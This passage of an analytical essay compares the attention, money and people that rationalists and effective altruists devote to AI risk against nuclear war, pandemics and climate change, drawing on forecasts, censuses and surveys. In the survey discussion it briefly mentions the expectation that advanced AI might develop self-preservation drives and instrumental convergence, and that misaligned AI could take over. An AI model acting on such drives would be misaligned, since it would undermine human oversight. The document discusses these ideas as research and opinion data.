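The result depends heavily on the last of the three probabilities, which has the least support. A species that lasts a million years has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of dying out in an ordinary year, but that figure doesn't apply to a year of global famine after a nuclear war. Luke Oman, a co-author of a study of nuclear winter, guessed that 150 million tonnes of soot would carry an extinction risk of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. The contributor replied that his own scenario involved less soot, so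 the risk should be lower. He also acknowledged that when a model produces such a small probability, most of the real risk may come from the chance that the model is wrong. He still considered extinction through war astronomically unlikely, because no war in history has come close to causing it.

He put the annual risk of extinction from AI at 1 in 100,000, about 1.7 million times his figure for nuclear war, and concluded that donors concerned about extinction should focus on AI. But much of that gap comes from his method. For AI, he started with the one-in-a-million extinction rate for mammals and raised it tenfold on judgement. For nuclear war, he applied the same rate only to a scenario in which a war and a famine had both happened, then lowered the result. The superforecasters, who judged both threats in the same way, estimated a fivefold difference. His stronger argument is that most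 nuclear wars would leave survivors in remote or less affected places, which many of the tournament's forecasters also believed.

The tournament's published comparison of threats leaves out climate change. A researcher estimated that risk in a report, completed around 2022, for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He expected about 2.7°C of warming under the policies of the time, with a 5% chance of 4°C and well under a 1% chance of 6°C. Burning all recoverable fossil fuels would probably cause about 7°C of warming. Even that would not start a runaway greenhouse effect, in which heating feeds on itself until the planet becomes uninhabitable. The Earth has been more than 17°C warmer several times without losing all its life.

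He struggled to get the direct risk of extinction above 1 in 100,000 over all time. For indirect risks, mainly a war between great powers, his best guess was around 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to get it above 1 in 1,000, which was Ord's figure. This estimate is less secure because hardly anyone has studied how warming affects the chance of war between major powers. He warned that putting numbers on the steps in his reasoning might make them look more precise than they were. He also found some plausible routes to enormous harm short of extinction. In some models, very high levels of carbon dioxide disrupt clouds and add 8°C of warming, which he thought could kill hundreds of millions of people, although falling emissions projections made that much less likely.

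### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Half of them gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. News reports in January 2024 presented this as researchers' estimate of the chance of extinction, leaving out loss of control.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes several objections to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main scientific society for AI, was among the about 20,000 researchers invited, but declined after reading the questions. For some questions, respondents had to assume that people would eventually build machines able to outperform humans at every task. Dietterich said that many researchers do not take this for granted, and that under this assumption almost any answer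 could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents had carefully analysed the risk. Tim van Erven took part but later regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is useful to know whether most researchers consider the danger real. Dietterich's objection to the assumption matters less if powerful AI is very likely anyway, as both sides of the 22-person project believed. His other objection is harder to answer, because a researcher who builds image-recognition software may know no more about the chance of extinction than a well-informed outsider. Researchers who accepted the survey invitation may also have been more interested in the danger than those who didn't respond.

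*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined the beliefs behind such numbers. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at a large machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, and 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Someone can consistently believe that a danger deserves researchers' attention and that other people exaggerate it, so people could cite the same survey for opposite conclusions.

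Field found two clusters of opinion. Some respondents saw future AI as a tool that people could always switch off, while others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, including self-preservation. The least worried respondents knew least about AI safety. About 63% of respondents had either never heard of *instrumental convergence* or only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all benefit from staying switched on and gaining resources. Field suggests that explaining such ideas better would help people discuss the risk. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so the survey does not show that learning about it makes people worry. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

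None of Field's nine statements compared AI with nuclear war or pandemics. A survey of AI researchers can show that concern extends beyond the rationalist community, but ranking AI against other threats also requires people who know about those threats.

### Forecasting something that has never happened

The format in which people give a probability can affect their estimate more than what they know about the threat. In a public survey that the institute ran alongside the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among experts, who had already thought about the subject, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. Even a thousandfold drop would reduce the superforecasters' 0.38%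 estimate for AI to about 1 in 260,000.

The ranking of the threats may be more reliable than the size of the estimates, because this kind of bias probably affects all of them. Forecasters have also given reasons for the ranking that others can examine. For nuclear war, they disagreed about whether to start from two bombings in 77 years or from no catastrophe at all. They also disagreed about whether smoke from burning cities would ruin harvests around the world. Better climate models could narrow the disagreement about smoke.

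Studies that use different thresholds are still hard to combine. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters about the chance that nuclear weapons will kill at least 10 million people by 2045. That death toll is about an eightieth of the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, so a high estimate for one is compatible with a low estimate for the other.

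Many more of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said that AGI exists; superforecasters put the chance at 1% and specialists at 9%. The answers will show which group understood AI progress better. But humanity's survival to 2100 would do little to settle the dispute about extinction, because both groups expected it. Someone who initially thought 0.38% and 3% equally likely to be the true risk should then consider the lower figure only about 3% more likely than the higher one.

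## Surveys: what rationalists say they fear most

In the early 2010s, most LessWrong members surveyed chose something other than AI as the likeliest cause of a global catastrophe, though the dispute over the rationalist agenda can give the opposite impression. Members ran ten censuses of the forum's readers between 2009 and 2023, using voluntary online questionnaires. Scott Alexander organised several of the early ones.

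### The likeliest disaster

In the 2012 census, which drew 1,195 responses, Alexander asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. An engineered pandemic came first with 23%, followed by environmental collapse with 14.5%, unfriendly AI with 13.5% and nuclear war with 13.1%. Another 8.4% chose a natural pandemic. In total, about 59% chose a pandemic, nuclear war or environmental collapse, roughly the threats that critics accuse the community of neglecting. One commenter was surprised that nearly a third had picked some kind of pandemic, and wondered whether the forum's discussions of existential risk were "somewhat misallocated".

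The question appeared in four censuses in a row:

| Census | Responses | Engineered pandemic | Unfriendly AI | Environmental collapse | Nuclear war | Natural pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,090 | 17.8% | 16.5% | 13.3% | 13.9% | 8.2% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 23% | 13.5% | 14.5% | 13.1% | 8.4% |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 22.8% | 14.2% | 15.3% | 12.8% | 8.8% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 20.6% | 16.2% | 14.5% | 15.8% | 7.5% |

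The options hardly changed, although the 2013 results describe environmental collapse as including global warming. *2011 Survey Results* gives 12.3% for ecological collapse, but 145 votes out of 1,090 is 13.3%. AI came within 14 votes of first place in 2011. It then fell to third, and by 2014 it had only returned to about where it started.

People can think one disaster is the most likely and another is the most important to work on. When the 2011 figures came out, a commenter thought they looked bad for the Singularity Institute, because 38.5% of respondents had read at least three-quarters of Yudkowsky's sequences but only 16.5% chose AI. Someone replied that if 83.5% had chosen it, people would have called that groupthink. Others pointed out that the question was about which disaster was most likely, not which was most worrying. The deadline of 2100 also mattered, because a quarter of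 those who gave a date for the singularity put it in 2150 or later, so they had little reason to expect AI to kill nearly everyone before the deadline.

The 2014 census supports this reading. Respondents rated their agreement with MIRI's mission at 3.9 out of 5 on average. Even if everyone who chose AI as the most likely disaster gave the mission a 5, the others would still have averaged about 3.7. Many people evidently approved of work on AI while thinking another disaster more likely. Respondents rated MIRI's effectiveness lower, at 3.2.

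### Later censuses

The 2023 results, from 558 people, include no breakdown by cause. In the closest question, respondents estimated the chance that humanity would reach 2100 without a catastrophe killing more than 90% of people.

| Census | Median chance of avoiding such a catastrophe | Median date for the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 80% | 2080 |
| 2014 | 80% | 2090 |
| 2023 | 65% | 2040 |

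The typical estimate of the danger rose from 20% to 35%, while the predicted date of the singularity moved 50 years closer. AI is an obvious explanation, but respondents had also just lived through Covid-19, and nobody asked them for their reasons. Some may also have given the opposite of what they meant, because the question's heading named the risk of catastrophe while its text asked for the chance of avoiding one. Fewer than a third of the 2023 respondents had taken an earlier census, so much of the change could come from different people answering.

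In 2023, the LessWrong team also asked more directly whether it had been good for the world that the site had become "extremely heavy in AI alignment content" over the previous three years. On a scale from 1 (no) to 10 (yes), the median answer was 7, and about 74% of respondents gave a 6 or higher. AI content was also a common answer when people named the best and worst things about LessWrong. The question covered only discussion on the site, and respondents did not have to say which other subjects deserved the space.

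The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) stayed open until January 2026 and encouraged people who consider themselves merely "rationalist adjacent" to take part. Census respondents have always included people on the edge of the community. In 2012 nearly half had never posted or commented on LessWrong, and 8% had never heard of the sequences. Alexander also knew people whose lives revolved around the community but who had never taken the census. The census is a better guide to the forum's readers than to the people who write its most influential posts or run its organisations.

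### Whether groups favour their own danger

The LessWrong member who suggested that every group favours its own danger claimed that people interested in a subject are the most likely to think it the most important. Programmers should therefore choose AI more often than others do, though he did not claim that most of them would. Another member checked this against the 2012 census, in which 14.4% of respondents in computing, including those in AI, chose AI and 23.7% chose an engineered pandemic.

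Both figures are almost the same as those for the whole census. About 455 respondents worked or studied in computing, which implies that roughly 13% of everyone else chose AI. With groups of this size, a gap this small could easily be due to chance. If a background in programming made people overrate AI, LessWrong's programmers should have chosen it much more often than its economists, lawyers and physicists, but they didn't.

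But the community might attract people who already worry about AI, whatever their job. Suppose that 2% of programmers and 2% of biologists consider AI the greatest threat, and that these people are seven times as likely as their colleagues to join a certain forum. About 12.5% of the programmers and biologists on the forum would then put AI first. Comparing the two professions would show no difference, even though the proportion of worried people would be about six times higher on the forum than outside it. A proper test would compare programmers who read LessWrong with programmers who don't, but the census covered only the first group.

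A member's comment on *2011 Survey Results* gives some evidence about who stays on the forum. The member measured how closely 822 respondents were tied to it by combining their karma (points from other users' votes), how much of the sequences they had read and how long they had been around. Those with closer ties were more likely to name AI as the likeliest disaster, expected the singularity sooner and gave humanity a worse chance of reaching 2100. These patterns held when the member left out length of membership, though the comment does not give the size of the effect.

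People who worry about AI may stay longer and read more, or the reading may persuade them to worry, which is no sign of bias if the arguments are good. Distinguishing these explanations would require following the same people for several years. Either way, the people who wrote most on LessWrong probably worried about AI more than those who only read it. That would help explain why the forum became known for AI even though its readers ranked pandemics first.

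How people found the site is some evidence against the idea that most came because they feared AI. In 2012, 22% arrived through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction about rational thinking, and a similar share had followed him from Overcoming Bias. The Harry Potter story was still the largest source of new readers in 2023.

Respondents' work has changed more. The share working in AI rose from 3.3% in 2012 to 15.6% in 2023. AI researchers may have joined the community, or existing members may have moved into a growing field. The finding about computing professionals predates this change, and the same test might well give a different result today.

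Rationalists' fears would deserve extra weight if rationalists judged probabilities unusually well, but the censuses give mixed evidence. In 2011 Alexander asked respondents when Isaac Newton published his *Principia* and how confident they were in their answers. Their confidence matched their accuracy more closely than it did in a general sample he had tested on other questions. A year later he asked when Thomas Bayes, the founder of Bayesian statistics, was born. People who were about 50% sure of their answer were right only 17% of the time, and experienced members did no better than newcomers. Alexander called the results "atrocious". One trivia question a year is a poor test of judgement, but these results give no reason to trust the community's ranking of threats more than other people's.

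### Leaders in the field

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders of work on existential risk. Its organisers surveyed attendees in February 2026, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. Attendees are a different group from LessWrong's readers, though the two overlap. In LessWrong's 2023 census, 28% of respondents considered themselves part of effective altruism and another 35% said "sorta".

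The median leader put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Disempowerment accounts for much of the estimated risk. One respondent put extinction below 10% and added that a future in which humans had lost power might not be bad. The 25% figure is therefore hard to compare with the much lower extinction forecasts of outside experts.

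The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The strongest support, at +0.78, was for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state. Improving the long-term future beyond mere survival scored +0.51, and preventing a takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14. Leaders who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on preventing such a takeover, while those who expected it later leaned towards less.

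Respondents could then choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. These leaders seem to agree with the think-tank head who saw political will as the bottleneck. But the question was about where to add resources, so a respondent who left out technical research could still have thought it should remain the largest field.

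One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain views, given them memos promoting those views and then polled them. He estimated that the invited group represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before they read the memos, and that some of the memos urging more work on human takeovers had become prominent because attendees voted for them.

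The critic also found the question about resources ambiguous, because some respondents may have asked for more of everything while others assumed a fixed total and had to cut something. The slightly negative score for misaligned AI is therefore hard to interpret. The preference for work on human takeovers is clearer, since 43 of the 59 wanted more of it. The 25% estimate was likely to be high whichever leaders the organisers invited, because people who doubt that existential risk is serious rarely become leaders in reducing it.

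### The British public

In July and August 2024 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It gave them no list to choose from. After weighting the sample to match the population, it estimated that 58% of British adults would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 25% cosmic events such as asteroid strikes. Only 9% would name AI, about the same share as natural disasters.

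Nearly everyone gave three answers, so AI made up about 3% of all the answers. In LessWrong's 2012 census, where each person could choose only one, 13.5% chose AI. The questions and dates differ, but the gap is large, and it supports a point made by the member who accused groups of favouring their own danger. He said in his defence that AI's share on LessWrong was very high compared with most communities, even if pandemics came first.

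More people choose AI when they see it on a list. In a 2023 YouGov poll, people in Britain could pick up to three threats, and 17% selected AI, behind nuclear war at 55%, climate change at 38%, pandemics at 29% and asteroids at 20%. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI on their own but find the danger plausible once somebody mentions it, or that they may worry about looking silly if they raise it first.

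The public can also rank AI low and still give extinction from AI a high probability. In an earlier survey by the same organisation, the median American put the chance of this happening by 2100 at around 15%, five times the median among AI specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament. The most common answer in the survey was about 1%. Question format probably had a large effect on such figures, as it did in the public survey run alongside the tournament.

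The British results fit the defenders' view that most people gave AI little thought, at least in 2024, two years before the attack on Hugging Face. But they are poor evidence about which threat is greatest. Climate change came first by a wide margin, although the researcher who studied it for MacAskill's book thought it very unlikely to cause extinction. People may have named the dangers they hear about most often, and readers of a forum full of posts about AI may do the same.

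## Counts: posts, money and people devoted to each threat

Before 2022, LessWrong had posts about AI but was not full of them. The site sorts posts with broad labels called core tags, which include Rationality, AI, Practical, Community, World Modeling and World Optimization. World Modeling covers subjects such as history, physics and economics. World Optimization covers large-scale ways to improve the world, so a general post about nuclear war or climate change would usually belong there. According to LessWrong's *The Core Tags*, moderators decide which of these tags apply to each post, and only a small percentage of posts get more than one.

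In 2022, the LessWrong team counted the site's posts by tag and published the results in *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days*. In 2021, no core tag applied to more than 30% of posts. From April 2022, the number of AI posts rose steeply while most other tags held steady, and the front page was often almost entirely about AI. The count excluded posts with negative scores, and a stricter cutoff made AI's share even higher, so the rise did not come mainly from posts that readers disliked.

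The writer linked the rise to several events that spring. Yudkowsky announced a "Death With Dignity" strategy for MIRI, in a post that treated human survival as unlikely, and later published a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Google presented PaLM, a large language model, and OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The writer had the impression that many members suddenly found the danger real and wrote posts to work out what they thought. Programmes that recruit alignment researchers had also begun to produce people who worked on AI safety full-time. People who work on a subject for a living tend to keep writing about it, whereas posts prompted only by alarm might have tapered off within months.

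The AI posts did keep coming. By late August 2026, LessWrong listed 20,017 posts under AI, or 43% of all uses of the core tags. Because some posts have two core tags, AI's share of posts must be slightly larger. The total goes back to the start of the site, so the share since 2022 is probably larger again. Narrower tags give some idea of how much attention each threat has received:

| Tag | Posts by August 2026 |
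|---|---|
| AI | 20,017 |
| AI Risk | 1,572 |
| AI Governance | 1,132 |
| Covid-19 | 959 |
| Biosecurity | 88 |
| Climate change | 69 |
| Nuclear War | 43 |

Petrov Day, the community's yearly commemoration of the 1983 false alarm, has 50 posts, more than the Nuclear War tag. These figures are rough because members have applied the narrower tags unevenly. The general AI tag also includes many posts about how AI systems work rather than their dangers, so AI Risk, itself a narrow tag, is a fairer comparison with the known threats. AI Risk has 37 times as many posts as Nuclear War and 23 times as many as Climate change, but only 1.5 times as many as Covid-19 and Biosecurity together.

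The Covid-19 posts show that the forum's members can turn to a known threat in an emergency. But they wrote eleven times as many posts about Covid-19 as about biosecurity in general, so preventing the next outbreak got far less attention than the one they were living through.

Some of the recent interest in AI may also have little to do with members' priorities. Lightcone Infrastructure, the charity that runs LessWrong, reported in December 2025 that new content on the site had more than tripled. Chatbots seemed to be sending hundreds or thousands of people a day to the site as a good place to discuss AI. Chatbots were also helping people write submissions, many of which broke the site's rules on AI-generated text.

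### How the site responded

In 2022 the LessWrong team was unsure whether the change was bad. Its post called AI the most urgent problem in the world, and the writer did not want to push anyone away from alignment research. But people with other things to contribute might arrive, see only AI and leave. The writer thought LessWrong benefited from varied people discussing varied subjects, and that this variety could disappear without anyone noticing at first.

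Some readers replied that they were already drifting away. One had stopped reading nearly all the AI posts and visited less often, because there were so many and they made so few references to earlier work. Another, who had no technical training and lived in a rural area, had hidden the AI tag because the subject caused severe anxiety. Some AI posts still appeared, and this reader had nearly blocked the whole site. But a member who had been there since the beginning came almost entirely for the AI discussions. People who reply to such a post tend to have strong feelings about it, so the replies don't show how common each reaction was.

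The team made a short introductory selection of Yudkowsky's essays, began rotating older series of posts on the front page, and limited archive recommendations to posts on rationality and world modelling. In January 2023 it gave new posts on those two subjects a ten-point bonus in the front-page ranking, unless readers had chosen their own settings. One member predicted that AI would still eventually crowd out every other subject unless it had a separate forum. The team had already considered moving AI discussion elsewhere, but thought this a strange solution because questions about AI had inspired much of the interest in rationality on the site.

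These changes did little for the known threats. World Optimization, the tag for most general posts about nuclear war or climate change, got no bonus. The team was trying to balance AI against the study of good reasoning rather than against other catastrophes.

In November 2025 Lightcone hosted 41 writers who each had to publish a blog post every day, which may have broadened the site more. They produced roughly 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong that month, and their posts earned an average of 50 points from readers' votes, compared with 28 for everyone else's. One user wrote that the range of topics had become much broader than it was two months earlier. Readers may therefore be more interested in subjects other than AI than the front page usually suggests, although nobody reported how many of these writers' posts were about AI.

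### Money

By about 2023, 80,000 Hours had estimated that the world spent between $1bn and $10bn a year on the threat of nuclear war, around $1bn on catastrophic pandemics, hundreds of billions of dollars on climate change and tens of millions on AI safety. It adjusted at least the nuclear and pandemic figures for quality, so money that only partly addresses the problem counts for less. On these estimates, each of the other three threats received at least ten times as much as AI safety.

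Those totals combine donors who behave very differently, so the table separates them, using approximate figures from the past few years. Some entries cover only one major funder, so the columns do not add up to world totals.

| Threat | Philanthropy | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Somewhat over $100m a year | About £66m a year for Britain's AI Security Institute; about $10m for its American counterpart | Unpublished |
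| Nuclear war | A little over $30m a year | About $2.5bn a year for the main American non-proliferation programme | Very little |
| Pandemics | $300m over five years from two foundations for new vaccines | About $1bn a year for the American agency that develops emergency drugs and vaccines | Unknown |
| Climate change | $9bn to $16bn a year | Hundreds of billions a year | More than $1 trillion a year, mostly investment for profit |

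The climate philanthropy estimate comes from the ClimateWorks Foundation. The other climate figures come from the Climate Policy Initiative, which tracks investment in clean energy and adaptation. The two foundations in the pandemic row are Gates and Wellcome, which each pledged $150m in 2022 to an international coalition for epidemic vaccines.

Philanthropies used to spend more on nuclear policy, nearly $50m a year in total. The MacArthur Foundation, long the largest funder, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field, after outside reviewers doubted that its programme could reach its main goal.

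Which threat is most neglected therefore depends on whose money we count. Nuclear war is the most neglected among private donors, who give it less than a third as much as AI safety, while AI is the most neglected among governments. The choice can also change where an extra dollar does more good. If doubling the spending on either risk would remove the same share of it, the tournament superforecasters' figures for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity imply that an extra dollar does about six times as much good on nuclear war when we count only philanthropy. When we count governments too, with roughly $200m a year for AI and $3bn for nuclear war, it does about eight times as much good on AI.

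The better comparison depends on whether governments already pay for what a donor would fund. They pay to guard uranium and inspect reactors, so a donor would add very little there. But a defence ministry is unlikely to pay an independent researcher to argue that its own missiles are dangerous. For such work, the $30m from philanthropy is a better measure of existing effort than the billions from governments. Philanthropic spending is also the better measure for independent research on AI companies, because the companies have little reason to pay for the strongest criticism of their plans.

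These figures leave out spending that adds to the danger. The Congressional Budget Office expects American nuclear forces to cost $946bn between 2025 and 2034, or about $95bn a year. That is roughly $3,000 for every dollar that philanthropists spend on nuclear risk, though supporters of deterrence would count some of it as protection. AI companies spend far more on making their systems more capable than on making them safe. Their safety spending is hard to estimate even in principle, because the same training can make a chatbot less dangerous and easier to sell.

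AI safety may not stay short of private money for long. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, committed $25bn to health and what it calls AI resilience, but set no firm timetable. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. By 2026 a newsletter for people seeking donations estimated that more than $37bn of the two companies' new wealth could be available for donation the following year. Donors may give that money to malaria charities or animal welfare instead, and some may never give it. But if only 5% went to AI safety, philanthropic spending on it would rise more than tenfold. The field would then resemble threat A in the invented example after its funding rose tenfold.

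The rationalist community's own institutions handle much smaller sums. Lightcone used $3.1m in donations in 2025 to cover LessWrong, its Berkeley conference centre and its other projects. It also helped build a system for dividing grants among applicants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and other funders used this system to distribute over $100m in five years, largely for existential risk and related work.

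This money is separate from most of effective altruism's. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder associated with that movement, no longer funds Lightcone. One of its grantmakers, who still thought LessWrong had done a lot of good, said its main donor had withdrawn from that broad area. Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety is therefore a poor measure of how rationalists divide their own money.

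### People

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the newest detailed count of AI safety workers, estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on policy, governance, advocacy and similar work. Its author had estimated 300 and 100 in 2022. For the new figures, the author listed organisations, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and then made what the author called an intuitive guess about the size of each.

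The growth is probably slower than these totals suggest. The author's model has the non-technical field growing by about 30% a year, which would turn 100 people into about 220 after three years. The rest of the increase to 500 must come largely from organisations that the earlier count missed. The model has technical work growing by about 21% a year, which would turn 300 people into about 530, much closer to the newer total.

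The new count may still be too low. It lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, but one commenter thought DeepMind's team had more than 40. Another noticed that each revision had raised the figures for earlier years, because some people had been working in the field before they were counted. He reasoned that if this pattern continues, the current figure is too low by a half or more, and the true number of technical workers could be between 900 and 1,200. The author accepted that including staff who worked on safety only some of the time could add a lot to the count.

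Some people in the count have little to do with the rationalists' concerns. The count includes 15 staff each at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which mostly study harms AI is already causing. About 85 of the non-technical workers are at public bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union. The rationalist community's share of AI risk researchers has probably fallen as governments and universities hire more people.

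Nuclear policy and biosecurity have no equivalent list, so any comparison has to use particular institutions:

| Institution | Approximate staff | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | 2,500 | Inspecting nuclear sites, as well as safety and civil uses of nuclear technology |
| Test-ban treaty organisation in Vienna | 300 | Detecting nuclear explosions |
| Support unit for the Biological Weapons Convention | 4 in 2020 | Helping countries carry out the ban on biological weapons |

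The two nuclear bodies together employ more people than the AI safety count includes, and national governments employ many more. Public health is a much larger profession than either, but the biological weapons unit was so small that two or three more people would have transformed it. The size of public health as a whole gives no sign of this. A comparison with climate change has the same difficulty. One commenter compared the AI safety figures with the number of people in green jobs, and another objected that few of those jobs involve research. Installing solar panels reduces emissions, but adding an installer has little in common with adding an alignment researcher.

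Headcounts also don't show what AI safety workers would otherwise be doing. A machine-learning researcher who gave up alignment would probably build commercial AI rather than go into nuclear diplomacy. But a biology student persuaded by a university group to switch to AI might otherwise have worked on vaccines. If one in ten of the 1,100 would otherwise have worked on a known threat, the loss would be 110 people. That would hardly affect work on climate change, but it could be serious for a small specialism such as preventing biological weapons. One in ten is a guess, and counting more organisations would not improve it.

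It is just as hard to infer from a headcount how much good people do. Hundreds of researchers can study the same few questions, and safety work that makes AI products more attractive could speed up the race to build stronger ones. One survey offers some help, though it is better evidence of what draws people into the field than of what they achieve there. In 2023 Coefficient Giving questioned about 350 people whose work on catastrophic risks it thought promising. In the results Lightcone published, about 125 named 80,000 Hours among the four influences that had mattered most to them, about 45 named Yudkowsky's writing, and 40 named other material on LessWrong. The grantmaker who described the survey warned that the people invited were likely to have had good experiences, and doubted that such a survey could detect harm.

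### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

80,000 Hours influences so many careers that its priorities affect more than its staff. In early 2025 it announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It had long ranked AI first among the world's problems but had also published research and advice on many others. It now planned to write mostly about AI, keeping its older articles available but less prominent.

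Its main reason was that the staff thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, much earlier than most of them had expected a few years before, and that far too few people were preparing for it. If they were right, someone who began a slow career change in 2028 might be too late, whereas advice on reducing nuclear risk would probably still be useful a decade later. The formula for neglectedness leaves out this urgency.

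One long-time supporter of effective altruism wrote on the EA Forum that the movement's interest in AGI had "gotten completely out of hand". He did not believe that AGI was near, and he missed the years around 2015, when he remembered global poverty as the main concern, animal welfare second and AGI marginal. He also complained that LessWrong's culture had displaced the movement's own. Other critics in the movement worried about newcomers, because 80,000 Hours had introduced many people to comparing causes, and someone who might have found pandemics or animal welfare there would now mostly find AI.

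Some replies distinguished what the movement talked about from what it did. One contributor agreed that its leaders had become more focused on AI, or more open about a focus they already had, but doubted that effective altruists were spending less on global health and animal welfare than in 2015. He found that Coefficient Giving's spending on those causes so far in 2025 was well below its 2018 level but well above its 2015 level, though he conceded that two months of grants were a small sample. Another thought that the major donors had changed their priorities but was less sure that many people had left other causes for AI.

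Much of the dispute about timing depends on forecasts, and 80,000 Hours has recently been closer to right than people who expected slow progress. Its critics have a stronger argument about comparative advantage. Unlike a forum full of programmers, 80,000 Hours advises graduates of all kinds, and some of its readers are much better suited to vaccine research or arms control than to anything in AI safety. Advice drawn mostly from one field is least useful to them, and nuclear policy, which has lost its largest private funder, could use more of them.

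## Experiments and attention data: whether concern about AI displaces other concerns

Critics who accuse rationalists of neglecting nuclear war, pandemics and climate change usually assume that those problems would get more attention if AI got less. Some assume the same about the public as a whole. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie argued that making extinction from AI a global priority would probably distract people from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises, because attention is finite and people take cues from one another about where to direct it.

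Most people who call AI risk a distraction mean that it distracts from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. The editors of *Nature* made this complaint in 2023, according to *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how people assess risks in public. A week later, the *Washington Post* quoted critics who accused AI-risk advocates of obsessing over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others. That accusation is closer to the one made against rationalists.

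### When worries compete

In 2021 the economist Daron Acemoglu advised readers to recognise the costs of existing AI and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". Scott Alexander quoted this advice in a reply, *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, and then asked in a second post, *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, why people so rarely argue this way about anything else. He had never heard anyone say people should worry about police faking evidence instead of police brutality, or about the civil war in Ethiopia instead of nuclear war.

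Alexander used two terms from economics to explain this. Two worries are complements if more concern about one increases concern about the other, and substitutes if it reduces it. Police brutality and faked evidence are probably complements, because a campaign against either makes people more suspicious of the police. Many pairs are neither. Stories about Congress and Covid-19 compete for newspaper space, but he thought this mattered no more than the competition between vineyards and space programmes for workers.

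Some of his readers had heard such arguments. One remembered articles from early 2020 that told people to worry about flu instead of the new coronavirus. Another thought the answer depended on the setting, since the Senate can debate only one bill at a time, while students talking in a dormitory can worry about everything. A third suggested that a subject crowds out others only when it already takes up a large share of attention. AI took up little of the public's attention in 2021, but it now takes up much of LessWrong's.

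Alexander accepted that causes might compete for money even if they don't compete for worry, because funders often earmark money for a purpose. A disability charity, for example, may have to choose between research on cures and support for people who are disabled now. But he denied that cutting funding for work on long-term AI risk would help Acemoglu's causes, because that funding came from donors who cared about existential risk. If the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants in this area, stopped funding AI work, he expected it to fund work on nuclear war, pandemics or other existential risks instead.

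This is a good answer to Acemoglu, but it helps the critics of the rationalist agenda, who say that AI takes money from those problems. Yudkowsky's theory of mental accounts also implies this. If donors keep one account for protecting humanity's future and another for helping the poor, a gift to AI safety is more likely to replace a gift to nuclear disarmament than a gift to a malaria charity.

A LessWrong member who called most talk of distraction silly still accepted that causes compete for donations and careers. Somebody who gives a tenth of their income to climate work, for example, has nothing left in that budget for heart disease. He thought people should settle such conflicts by comparing how much good each choice would do.

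### The finite pool of worry

The *finite pool of worry* hypothesis, associated with the psychologist Elke Weber, holds that people can worry only so much, so concern about the environment falls when other worries grow. It gained some support after the 2008 financial crisis, when the recession seemed to reduce concern about climate change in Britain and the United States.

Covid-19 was a harder test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, when the country was still in a fairly strict lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to respondents' own families, the average answer fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. In June 2020, 55% thought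 climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than Covid-19, and 33% thought the opposite.

People did talk about climate change less. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145% of tweets from identifiable British locations in the year before the pandemic took hold, and in 0.064% between March and August 2020. Unless the total number of tweets more than doubled, the number that mentioned the climate also fell.

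Large protests and the Australian wildfires between the two surveys could have raised concern about climate change and hidden a fall caused by Covid-19. But Evensen and colleagues found that views changed no differently among people who had heard about such events than among those who hadn't. They suggest that climate change had become a permanent worry for many people. Concern about a newer or less familiar danger might be easier to displace.

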